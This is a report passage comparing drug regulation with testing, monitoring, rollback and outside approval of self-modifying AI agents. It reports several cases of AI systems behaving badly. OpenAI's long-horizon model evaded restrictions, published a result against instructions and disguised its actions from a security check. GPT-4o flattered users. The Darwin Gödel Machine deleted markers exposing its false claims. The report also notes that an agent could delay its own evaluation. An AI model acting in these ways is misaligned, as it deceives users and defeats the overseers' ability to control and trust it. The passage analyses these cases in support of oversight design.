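Drugs that are safe alone can be dangerous together. Terfenadine, an allergy medicine sold in the United States as Seldane, was safe for most people because the liver quickly broke it down. The antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks the enzyme that does this. In people who took both, terfenadine could build up enough to cause dangerous heart rhythms, and some patients died. A trial of terfenadine in people who took nothing else could not have revealed this, no matter how many patients it included.

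The same can happen to an agent that tests two changes separately. Suppose one change makes it delete its notes after each task to save space, and another makes it record unfinished work in those notes instead of in a separate file. Each is harmless when tested against the current version. If the agent adopts both, it loses track of every job it didn't finish in one go.

Testing changes one after another prevents some of this, because each trial includes the changes already adopted. The danger comes from testing changes in parallel and adopting all those that pass. Feng and colleagues' strict policies address a similar case: if one update is approved while another is still on trial, the second must also pass a comparison with the first before replacing it. An agent that tests ten changes in parallel should likewise run one more trial of the combination before adopting them together.

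Even a trial of the combination must include tasks where the changes interact. In the example, every job that fits in one session would go well, so a trial made up only of such jobs would miss the problem. The agent should therefore identify the files, tools and instructions that two changes share, and write tasks that use them. Twenty changes that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, so the agent can't test them all, but it only needs to test the ones it might use. If it removes the fifth of its twenty changes, for example, it creates a version it has never run, and that version needs a trial like any other.

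Interactions can also be helpful. HIV quickly becomes resistant to most single drugs, but a combination of three can control it for decades because a virus that resists one is still vulnerable to the others. Doctors might have discarded all three if they had judged each drug only by its lasting effect on its own. An agent that tests one change at a time may make this mistake. For example, it would reject both a habit of keeping notes and a tool for searching them, because each is useless without the other. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly avoided this problem by keeping weaker agents in its archive.

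Medicine can test how two drugs interact with a factorial trial, which splits patients into four groups that receive neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks with neither change, 60% with only the search tool, 59% with only the notes, and 66% with both. Adding the separate effects would predict 59% for the pair, so the interaction adds 7 points. Measuring an interaction takes about four times as many tasks as measuring the average effect of one change of the same size, so the agent should save this design for changes it has reason to think will work together. If it doesn't need to know how much each part contributes, it can propose the pair as a single change, which also uses only one test from its error budget.

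## What can be learned after a change is adopted, and can it still be withdrawn?

No trial can include every combination of changes or every kind of job, so an agent will discover some harms only after it adopts a change. Regulators have the same problem with drugs, and for about sixty years they have collected evidence from patients after a drug goes on sale.

### How regulators find harms in ordinary use

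Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 in response to thalidomide. Doctors who suspected that a drug had harmed a patient filled in a yellow card and sent it to the regulator. Patients can now report too. The FDA's database holds reports that doctors and consumers send through MedWatch and reports that drug companies must pass on. Under both systems, people can report a suspected harm without proving that the drug caused it.

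These databases leave out people who took a drug and stayed well, so analysts can't use them to calculate how often the drug does harm. Instead, they compare the share of each drug's reports that mention a particular harm. For example, if 40 of a regulator's 1,000 reports about a new drug describe liver damage, analysts compare that 4% with the share for other drugs.

| | Reports of liver damage | Other reports | All reports | Share with liver damage |
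|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 | 1% |

The reporting ratio, the new drug's share divided by the share for all other drugs, is 4 here. A common rule of thumb is to investigate if the ratio is at least 2, there are three or more reports, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Doctors report only a small fraction of the harms they see, often estimated at less than a tenth. If they under-report every harm equally, the ratio stays the same, because halving every number in the table still gives 4. But once newspapers mention a possible link with liver damage, doctors may report more of the cases they see in people on the new drug, which would raise the ratio even if the drug is harmless. The ratio can also be too low. If the new drug caused 3,000 extra reports of headaches, liver damage would make up only 1% of its reports,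 and the ratio would fall to 1.

A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate a drug, but it doesn't measure the drug's risk. It also depends on doctors suspecting the drug, which few would have done when a patient on Vioxx had a heart attack.

The FDA's Sentinel system uses existing health records, so it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting that a drug caused harm. The agency sends a question to insurers and health systems, which run the same analysis on their own records and send back the totals. The records include people who took the drug and stayed well, so analysts can calculate how often a harm occurs and compare it with the rate among people on another drug. The FDA team's study of painkiller users in California made this kind of comparison. Patients aren't randomly assigned to the drugs, so other differences between the groups can distort the results.

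### How often approved drugs turn out to have new risks

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety announcements. About a third of the drugs (71) had at least one of these events, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years. Events were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant based on a surrogate endpoint.

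Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. In most cases the FDA learned something that changed how doctors should use the drug, and the drug stayed on sale. An agent should likewise expect that most of what it learns about its own changes will affect how it uses them, without requiring it to withdraw them. If a new editing tool damages very long files, the agent can stop using it on those files and keep it for the rest.

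In 2007 the US Congress expanded the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs approved before and after the change took effect. The FDA took a safety action within five years for 20.7% of the earlier drugs and 14.4% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among drugs with an action in those five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The agency may have become faster at finding harms, but the study can't show that the law was the reason.

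The number of drugs found to have a safety action after approval depends heavily on which actions researchers count. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years, but they included ordinary additions to the warnings on the label. Boxed warnings, announcements and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52, or 23%.

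The same study found that safety actions were more common among drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses (12 of 13, against 24 of the other 39). Looking for harm may have uncovered more of it, or the FDA may have asked for safety analyses when it already had doubts about a drug. Either way, an agent that finds few problems after a change needs to know how thoroughly it looked for them.

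### Promised studies that companies finish late or never

The FDA can approve a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies. Steven Woloshin and colleagues checked 614 studies the agency had required in 2009 and 2010. RAPS, a society for specialists in drug regulation, reported in its *FDA disputes article* that after five to six years, companies had completed 54% of them, another 25% were delayed or still running, and 20% had not started. The FDA replied that 88% of all its required studies were on schedule, according to The Rheumatologist.

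Both claims can be true. In the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, a study that hasn't begun counts as on schedule until its planned start date passes, so a company can be on schedule five years after approval without having enrolled any patients. The FDA's figure also included recent requirements, which had had less time to fall behind. The share of completed studies matters more to a patient taking the drug than the share on schedule.

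The more recent record is mixed. Of the 316 studies that the FDA required in its 2018 financial year, companies had completed 35% by September 2024 and were late with 24%, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. Companies were due to send the agency 750 progress reports on such studies in the 2024 financial year, and the agency never received 13% of them.

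*Study* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a more favourable result from Maximilian Siebert and colleagues, who found 88 post-approval trials for 370 drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. Companies had completed 76 of them. But the FDA has set about 300 requirements a year since 2018, so 88 trials can be only a small part of the total. Companies also published results for only 75% of safety trials, compared with 94% of trials that tested whether the drug worked.

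Canada has had similar trouble with drugs it approved conditionally. As of May 2022, 25 of them had not met their conditions after at least four years, according to *Lessons from Canada's notice of compliance with conditions policy*, although the regulator may have had some results it had not yet reviewed.

A company must finish its trials before it can sell a drug. After approval, sales continue whether or not the company finishes the next study, which might produce unfavorable results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the company still has some reason to cooperate, because it will want the regulator to approve its future drugs.

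Once an agent is busy with its next change, it has even less reason than a drug company to go back and study an old one. It could solve this by giving each change an expiry date, so that the previous version returns automatically after, say, 10,000 tasks unless a follow-up study has been done and the change has passed. The agent would then lose the change if it left the study unfinished, whereas a company that leaves a phase IV study unfinished usually faces little penalty.

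### Why some copies should keep the old version

An agent's records are much better than a regulator's. Its logs can cover every task, including those that went well, so it can calculate how often a harm occurs. Evidence reaches the logs even if nobody suspects the change. The logs miss what happens elsewhere, such as an attack on a program that the agent wrote months ago. Some users also run agents on their own computers and share no logs. The developer of such an agent may have only complaints, and can use the reporting ratio to compare those about the new version with those about the old one.

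Even complete logs can't show what would have happened without the change. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 studies of drugs already on sale, and none of the studies had a comparison group. One study recorded adverse events in 8.5% of patients and another in 40%, but neither could show how many of those events the drug had caused.

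If an agent installs a change on all its copies at once, it has no unchanged copies left for comparison. Suppose it does 100,000 tasks a month, and its rate of wrongly deleted files rises from 1% to 1.5% after the change. The change may have caused the rise, or a new customer may have unusually messy folders.

The remedy is to keep some copies on the old version and assign tasks to old and new copies at random. Suppose the old copies get a tenth of the tasks. They will wrongly delete about 100 files in the month if the change caused the extra deletions, and about 150 if the work has become harder. Chance rarely produces a gap that large. With only 1% of the tasks, the old copies would delete about 10 or 15, which the agent could easily confuse.

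Keeping old copies at work also allows failures that the change would have prevented. If the change prevents a failure on one task in 100, the 10,000 tasks done by old copies will include 100 avoidable failures. So the agent should decide in advance when the comparison will end, and allow more time if it expects harms that are slow to appear.

The two groups must also keep separate memories while the comparison lasts. If the modified copies write misleading notes into a shared memory, the old copies will read them and start to make the same mistakes. The failure rates will then rise together, and the agent will conclude that the change is harmless.

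If the agent has already upgraded every copy, it can still give last month's tasks to a saved copy of the old version and compare the results. This works for tasks it can recreate, such as fixing a bug in a stored version of a program, but not for a conversation with a customer who would have replied differently to the old version.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described two cases in which it released a model and then withdrew it. Both show what a developer can learn from use that its tests missed, though neither involved a model modifying itself.

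In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update generally scored well on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people on the old one, and users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts who tried it felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

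The A/B test had a control group and real users, which most laboratory tests lack, but its endpoint was user approval. People tend to like flattery, so their approval was a poor surrogate for whether the model was good for them. A test with ten times as many users would probably have shown an even clearer preference for the update.

The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that, together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

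OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its monitoring, including user feedback, had revealed a problem. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Drug regulators typically took four years to act on a new risk, but the two cases are hard to compare because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and the flattery was common and easy to see. If the model had encouraged only a few people in distress, OpenAI might have taken far longer to notice.

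OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, even when the metrics look good. An agent could adopt the same rule by giving its users a way to object to a change without first having to measure the harm.

### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for a very long time. OpenAI first gave it to a limited number of people inside the company and monitored it. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it got past the restrictions and published a result on a public website, although it had instructions to share the result only inside the company. In another, it disguised what it was doing so that a security check wouldn't stop it.

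OpenAI's existing tests had not covered such behaviour, and many of its safeguards checked one action at a time. Each step in a long job could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs.
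- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long jobs.

OpenAI tested the monitoring by recreating a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and by July 2026 it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers a few weeks of use and depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what counts as serious. The monitor was also tested on failures its designers already knew about, which gave it an advantage.

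Thalidomide returned in a similar way. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood. Only registered doctors could prescribe it and only registered pharmacies could dispense it. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and patients could get at most four weeks' supply at a time. In Brazil, where many people with leprosy took the drug, formal controls did not stop it from injuring children long after other countries had withdrawn it.

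The controls on thalidomide could be precise because doctors knew who was in danger and when. OpenAI knew less about when its model would misbehave, so it had to watch every long job. Before an agent brings back a change it has withdrawn, it should therefore find out when the change does harm. If a habit of deleting old notes causes trouble only in jobs that last several days, the agent can safely use it for short ones. Something the agent can't alter should enforce the limit, since the agent might otherwise count a three-day job as short.

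### Keeping a change only while it pays

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a system that withdraws its own changes automatically. It earns rewards as it works, and before each change it saves what it needs to restore its old settings. From time to time it runs the success-story algorithm, which undoes changes that have not led to a higher rate of reward.

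Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the times of the saved checkpoints, oldest first. The system keeps all its changes only if

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < …

Each term is the average reward per unit of time since a particular point. The first covers the system's whole life, the next covers the time since the oldest checkpoint, and so on. The averages must rise from each checkpoint to the next. If the average since the newest checkpoint isn't higher than the average since the one before it, the system undoes everything it changed after the newest checkpoint, then repeats the test on the remaining checkpoints.

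Suppose an agent fixes 100 bugs in its first 100 hours, then adopts change A and fixes 150 in the next 100 hours. It then adopts change B and fixes 140 in the 100 hours after that.

| Counting from | Hours | Bugs fixed | Bugs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 300 | 390 | 1.30 |
| Change A | 200 | 290 | 1.45 |
| Change B | 100 | 140 | 1.40 |

The average since B is lower than the average since A, so the agent undoes B. It was working faster with B than its lifetime average, but it had been faster still with A alone. It then compares the average since A with the average since the start, and keeps A.

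The system also counts time spent on learning and testing, so a change that needs a lot of practice has to improve results enough to make up for that time. It judges each change by everything that followed it. If a habit of keeping notes helps only once the agent learns to search them, the habit still gets part of the credit for the success of those searches. Because the system undoes its newest changes first, it always returns to a version it has already run.

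In one experiment, a simulated agent searched for programs to reach increasingly distant goals in a maze. After each success, it became more likely to use the instructions that had worked. The simplest route to the fifth goal gave it habits that didn't suit the sixth. Because it then searched for a long time without reward, an algorithm undid some of those habits, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner. The first time the agent had to reach all six goals, it needed about 85,000 steps with the algorithm and 192,000 without it. By the end, the agent with the algorithm had kept 63 changes, compared with 996 for an agent that never undid any, and had used less than half as many steps overall.

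In another experiment, two learning agents had to fetch keys and open two locked doors for each other to reach a goal. Schmidhuber (2017) recalled in a talk that they needed about 300,000 steps at first and about 5,000 in the end.

### Where the success-story algorithm can go wrong

The algorithm compares an agent with its own past, so it can't tell whether results changed because of the modification or because the work got easier or harder. If customers send simpler bugs after a change, the agent fixes more per hour and keeps the change, and if they send harder ones, it may undo a real improvement. Schmidhuber and colleagues say the method makes little sense where rewards fall constantly no matter what the agent does. Keeping a group of copies on the old version for comparison would help here too.

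The algorithm can also keep a harmful change because a good one follows it. Suppose that at hour 300 the agent adopts a very good change C instead of running the algorithm, then runs the algorithm at hour 400. If C raises the rate to 3 bugs an hour, the average since B is 2.2, compared with about 1.97 since A, so the algorithm keeps B. More frequent checks would prevent this, but they would give slow improvements less time to show a benefit.

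Schmidhuber and colleagues let the agent's own program influence how long it waits before the next check, because nobody knows in advance how long a change needs to produce a benefit. They note that the system can use this to protect itself from evaluation for a time. Their simulated agents had little to gain from delaying a check, but an agent that wants to keep a change has a reason to delay, so the schedule should be outside its control.

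The reward can also be a poor measure of what matters. If the reward were one point for each thumbs-up, an agent using this criterion would probably have kept the flattering version of GPT-4o, since users seemed to like it.

The algorithm also requires much less evidence than the acceptance rules based on an error budget. A useless change has about an even chance of passing its first check by luck, but the system can remove it at a later check, since Schmidhuber and colleagues never treat a change as permanently safe. Agents with users could combine the two methods by requiring strong evidence before adopting a change and undoing it if later evidence no longer supports it.

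### What a checkpoint can't bring back

A checkpoint can restore the agent exactly if it includes the agent's memory, tools and settings as well as its weights. Restoring the agent does not reverse the effects the modified version had on the world. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, the flattery stopped, but the rollback did not undo any decisions people had made on the modified model's advice.

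Withdrawing a drug doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx didn't repair the hearts the drug had damaged. Harm can also appear after a drug is withdrawn. American doctors gave diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage for about thirty years, until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. Many of the daughters were still children, so doctors had to trace them and examine them for years afterwards.

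An agent that withdraws a change likewise has to find and recheck every program that the faulty version wrote, so it needs a record of which version did each task. Keeping this record is much easier for an agent than for a hospital, since the agent can label each piece of work when it finishes.

Some effects spread beyond the agent's reach. OpenAI's long-horizon model found a better way to train a small language model and published it without permission by entering it in a public contest. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries used or credited the method, including one from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. This did no obvious damage, but a leaked password or a flaw in shared code would have spread as easily. Restoring the old version of an agent also won't change a new model that a developer has already trained on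 the modified version's work.

Withdrawing a change can also do harm. If the agent restores its memory from a month ago, it will lose the misleading notes, but it will also forget that a customer has since moved, and may send a parcel to the old address. The old version may be unable to read files that the modified version saved in a new format. The agent should therefore store what it learns about the world separately from changes to how it works. Before it adopts a change, it should practise withdrawing it by letting the old version take over a few unfinished jobs.

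The agent can also choose actions that are easy to reverse while a change is new. If it moves unwanted files to a holding folder for a month instead of deleting them, it can restore the files as well as withdraw the change. It can save emails as drafts for a person to send.

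## Would approval by an outside body work for an agent that changes itself?

OpenAI decided for itself when to release the flattering version of GPT-4o, when to withdraw it, and when its long-horizon model was safe to use again. A drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and some researchers and campaigners want a regulator with the same power over AI. An agent that rewrites itself many times a day would be hard to regulate this way, because each rewrite could count as a new product that needs approval.

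### The case for a veto

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. A company that needs approval runs more tests, because a regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would have collected on its own.

Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell argued for such a system in a 2019 article, *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*. In a passage quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), they wrote that people need to know how algorithms work and where companies use them, to protect individual thought and the health of politics. They wanted a body with the authority of a government agency and the technical knowledge of an organisation like ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses.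 It would examine code only when set triggers were met, and the triggers would also determine how closely it looked, much as the FDA is stricter with medicines than with food supplements.

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop made a more detailed proposal in *Safe before Sale*, a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would have to prove to a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it, and the regulator would keep checking the model during development and use.

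The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, considers approval before sale potentially the strongest tool a regulator has. A rich company can treat a fine as a business expense, but it earns nothing from a product it is not allowed to sell. The institute also argues that requiring approval produces knowledge, since drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked until a regulator demanded evidence. It wants regulators to ask both whether an AI product works and whether it is safe, because nobody can weigh a risk against an unknown benefit.

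The institute takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It thinks the FDA's approach fits particular uses of AI better than the general models behind them, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might do. By that reasoning, an agent that only processes insurance claims would be easier to approve than a general assistant. But if the claims agent can give itself new tools, it can give itself a broader job, so the approval would have to limit the job too.

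### What makes drug approval work

Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that let the FDA use its veto effectively, and they doubt that the most advanced AI models meet them yet. They wrote about models in general, so applying their conditions to a self-modifying agent is this report's inference.

A drug regulator approves an identifiable product, and can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. An agent that makes ten changes a day goes through 3,650 versions a year, and evidence about one version may not hold for another. If 1,000 copies edit themselves separately, they could become 1,000 different agents within a day. A regulator would need a rule for which changes make a new agent, and the rule would have to cover small edits that add up to a large change.

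Drug regulators know that many drugs damage the liver, and they have good methods for estimating how often. With advanced AI, people may be able to name a possible harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be harms nobody has imagined. A self-modifying agent has both measurable and unmeasurable risks. It can measure how often a change makes it delete the wrong file, but not what else that change will lead it to alter.

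**Observable testing and development.** A company can't easily hide a drug trial, because it has to register the drug with the FDA and involve hospitals and doctors. An agent can secretly test a change on 5,000 tasks overnight, then repeat the trial until it gets a good result. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators might detect the training of large models by its use of computing power, but an agent that edits its own instructions uses hardly any. So its developer would have to record every trial in a log the agent can't alter. With a complete log, a regulator could see more of the agent's failed experiments than the FDA usually sees of a company's.

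The FDA can enforce drug approval by acting against a company that sells an unapproved drug, and insurers and pharmacies make such a drug hard to sell. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers could enforce approval even more directly, by refusing to start any version whose digital fingerprint isn't on an approved list. But approval is hard to enforce if people run the agent on their own computers, or if its developer is in a country that doesn't require approval.

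Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-defined, measurable risks the greatest obstacles, but they don't claim that either is permanent. US drug law began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale. Regulators gained control over new drugs only decades later, after advances in pharmacology and statistics.

### Approving the harmful and refusing the useful

A regulator can approve a harmful product, or it can refuse or delay a useful one. People usually notice these mistakes in different ways.

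| Mistake | How people notice it with drugs | How they could notice it with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving something harmful | Patients fall ill, and doctors or researchers connect the illness with the drug | The modified version does more harm than copies kept on the old version |
| Refusing or delaying something useful | Researchers compare death rates or drug use with a country that approved it earlier | An isolated copy with the refused change does better on the same tasks |

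*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that FDA officials are too cautious because they get the blame when an approved drug injures someone, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for approval. The post responds to Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, who had said the government was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after they were "proven safe", like drugs.

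The post's main example is beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and the post cites estimates that delays in approving beta blockers caused thousands of American deaths a year. These estimates depend on how many people would have taken the drugs. But there is good evidence that the United States was slower than Europe to approve drugs in that period, a gap known as the drug lag.

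In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs introduced each year had more than halved after the 1962 amendments that followed thalidomide. Drug companies' research productivity also fell in Britain, though by less, so the law wasn't the only cause.

The lag shrank after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and reviews became faster. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that nearly two-thirds of the new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe between 2001 and 2010 were available in the United States first. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to harm from drugs that companies later withdrew. Withdrawals are a small part of the safety problems that appear after approval, so the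 true loss may have been higher.

The extra heart attacks caused by Vioxx looked like ordinary ones, so approving a harmful drug can cause deaths that go unnoticed, just as delaying a good drug can. An agent's regulator could also approve a harmful change or delay a good one without noticing the harm, unless it required the comparisons in the table.

According to the post, a drug also takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be out of date in 10 to 15 months. Most of a drug's development time goes on research and trials, since the FDA aims to review an ordinary application in about ten months. A self-modifying agent might instead finish a trial in a day and then wait a month for a person to read the results. If it proposed ten changes a day, about 300 would be waiting at any time, most of them tested against a version that the agent no longer used.

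The value of waiting depends on how much damage a bad change would do. Suppose 60% of an agent's proposals are useful, and each would prevent 1,000 failed tasks a month. Another 10% are harmful, and the rest make no difference. A month's review that caught every harmful change would cause an average of 600 extra failures per proposal by delaying useful changes. It would therefore reduce total failures only if a harmful change would otherwise cause more than 6,000 equally serious failures before the agent withdrew it. A clumsy editing tool is unlikely to do that much harm, but a change that exposes customers' passwords might well do so. A regulator should therefore insist on a slow review only when a change could do severe or irreversible harm.

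Critics also say that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays that would ruin a start-up. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can watch them all. Its success may therefore depend partly on the concentration that critics fear. An agent that modifies itself would add to large companies' advantage if each change needed a separate application, because a small developer would soon have thousands to file.

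### The FDA's plans for software that changes

The FDA already regulates some products that change after approval. Medical software that learns from data, such as a program for finding strokes in brain scans, can improve if its maker retrains it. A significant change, however, could require a new application.

In April 2019 the agency published a discussion paper that proposed reviewing future changes in advance. A maker would state what it expected to change and how it would make and test each change. If a later change stayed within those limits, the maker could record and install it without applying again.

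One example in the paper was software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for dermatologists. If the maker had planned to extend it to other smartphones, the maker could release the new version once it passed the agreed tests. But a version for patients to use themselves would bring risks the plan didn't cover, so the FDA would have to review it.

In February 2020 the FDA authorised software that guides people taking ultrasound images of the heart, and the authorisation included a plan of this kind. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023, final guidance in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan and expects it to have three parts. The last column of the table lists what each part might contain for a coding agent.

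| Part of the plan | What the maker of medical software provides | What the developer of a coding agent might provide |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it plans, and whether people or the software will make them | New tools for reading and editing files, but no change to goals, permissions or tests |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and install each change, with pass marks | The stages of the trial, the acceptance rule and the error budget |
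| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | The harm each kind of edit could do, and which edits might interact |

A change that fails its tests can't go ahead under the plan, and the maker generally has to submit a new application to change the plan itself. Wu and colleagues' protected verification layer follows the same principle, since an agent that could lower its own pass marks could pass without improving.

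The 2022 law also limits bio-creep. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. They may compare it only with the version the FDA cleared, not with one changed later under a plan.

### Approving the procedure instead of each change

A plan solves the speed problem for changes the maker can foresee. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. But an agent that modifies itself is useful partly because it finds improvements nobody listed. A regulator could instead approve the procedure by which the agent accepts changes, and limit what that procedure may alter. Feng and colleagues' approval policies are such procedures.

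The regulator would then need to test the procedure. It could write 300 harmful changes, mix them with useful ones, and see which the procedure accepts. If the procedure rejected all 300 harmful ones, the rule of three would put its rate of accepting such changes below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the agent proposed one harmful change a day, up to about four a year could still get through. The regulator would also need to check that the procedure accepts useful changes, because a procedure that rejected everything would also reject all 300 harmful ones.

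Even a good result would apply only to harms like those the regulator thought of. An agent might propose a change that no person would write, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it deleted the markers that revealed its false claims. So the test should include harmful changes that real agents have made, and the regulator should add new ones as it learns of them.

Approving a procedure also concentrates the risk. If the FDA misjudges a drug, the mistake affects the people who take it, but a procedure that misses slow damage to an agent's memory will keep letting such damage through, perhaps in every agent that uses it. So the approval should expire after a set number of changes, when people would compare the latest version with the one they first approved.

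Some changes would still need a separate review. An agent with permission to improve its spreadsheet tools might propose adding a tool for sending payments. It could test the tool on an isolated copy, but it could not use the tool until the regulator approved it. The procedure solves the speed problem only if it covers most of the agent's useful changes. Limits wide enough to include every useful change would probably include many dangerous ones.

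Medical software such as a program that looks for strokes has a narrow job, and doctors can usually find out later whether it was right. Neither is true of a general assistant, so the FDA's experience with these plans is better evidence that outside approval would work for specialised agents than for general ones.

### How the United States vets new models

The United States has no approval system for advanced AI models, although the government tests some of them before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June.

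The order told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and related work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

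Earlier drafts of the executive order were stricter. They set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). People briefed on it told reporters that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models,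 top official says* (2026).

Critics warn that keeping the US government's AI rulebook secret may let the government quietly decide which companies get a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But the government could publish its criteria without the questions, just as the FDA explains what evidence it wants.

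The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it, because no outside expert can then catch a mistake. The federation proposes that independent, government-funded research centres assess the models, while officials keep the final decision. This would restore some of the separation of roles found in drug trials.

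The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the voluntary system already works like a licence. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said the rule was so hard to apply that it had to shut the models down, and the government lifted the controls only after private talks. According to Cato, the government based its decision on verbal evidence, without an expert report. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval, but considers it better in one respect, because a regulator set up by law has to give reasons that companies can challenge.

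This one episode doesn't show that the government would punish every company that refused to take part, but it is a good argument for writing down the grounds for refusing approval before using a veto. The developer of a self-modifying agent would need those grounds even more than other companies, because it can't tell its agent to avoid crossing a secret threshold.

The government's capacity to test models is also limited. The Commerce Department's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, two former officials said. Critics fear political influence over the findings, while supporters think the arrangement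 could bring the centre more attention and money. FDA reviews became faster when the agency could pay for more reviewers, so a small centre that had to approve every model would probably cause delays like the drug lag.

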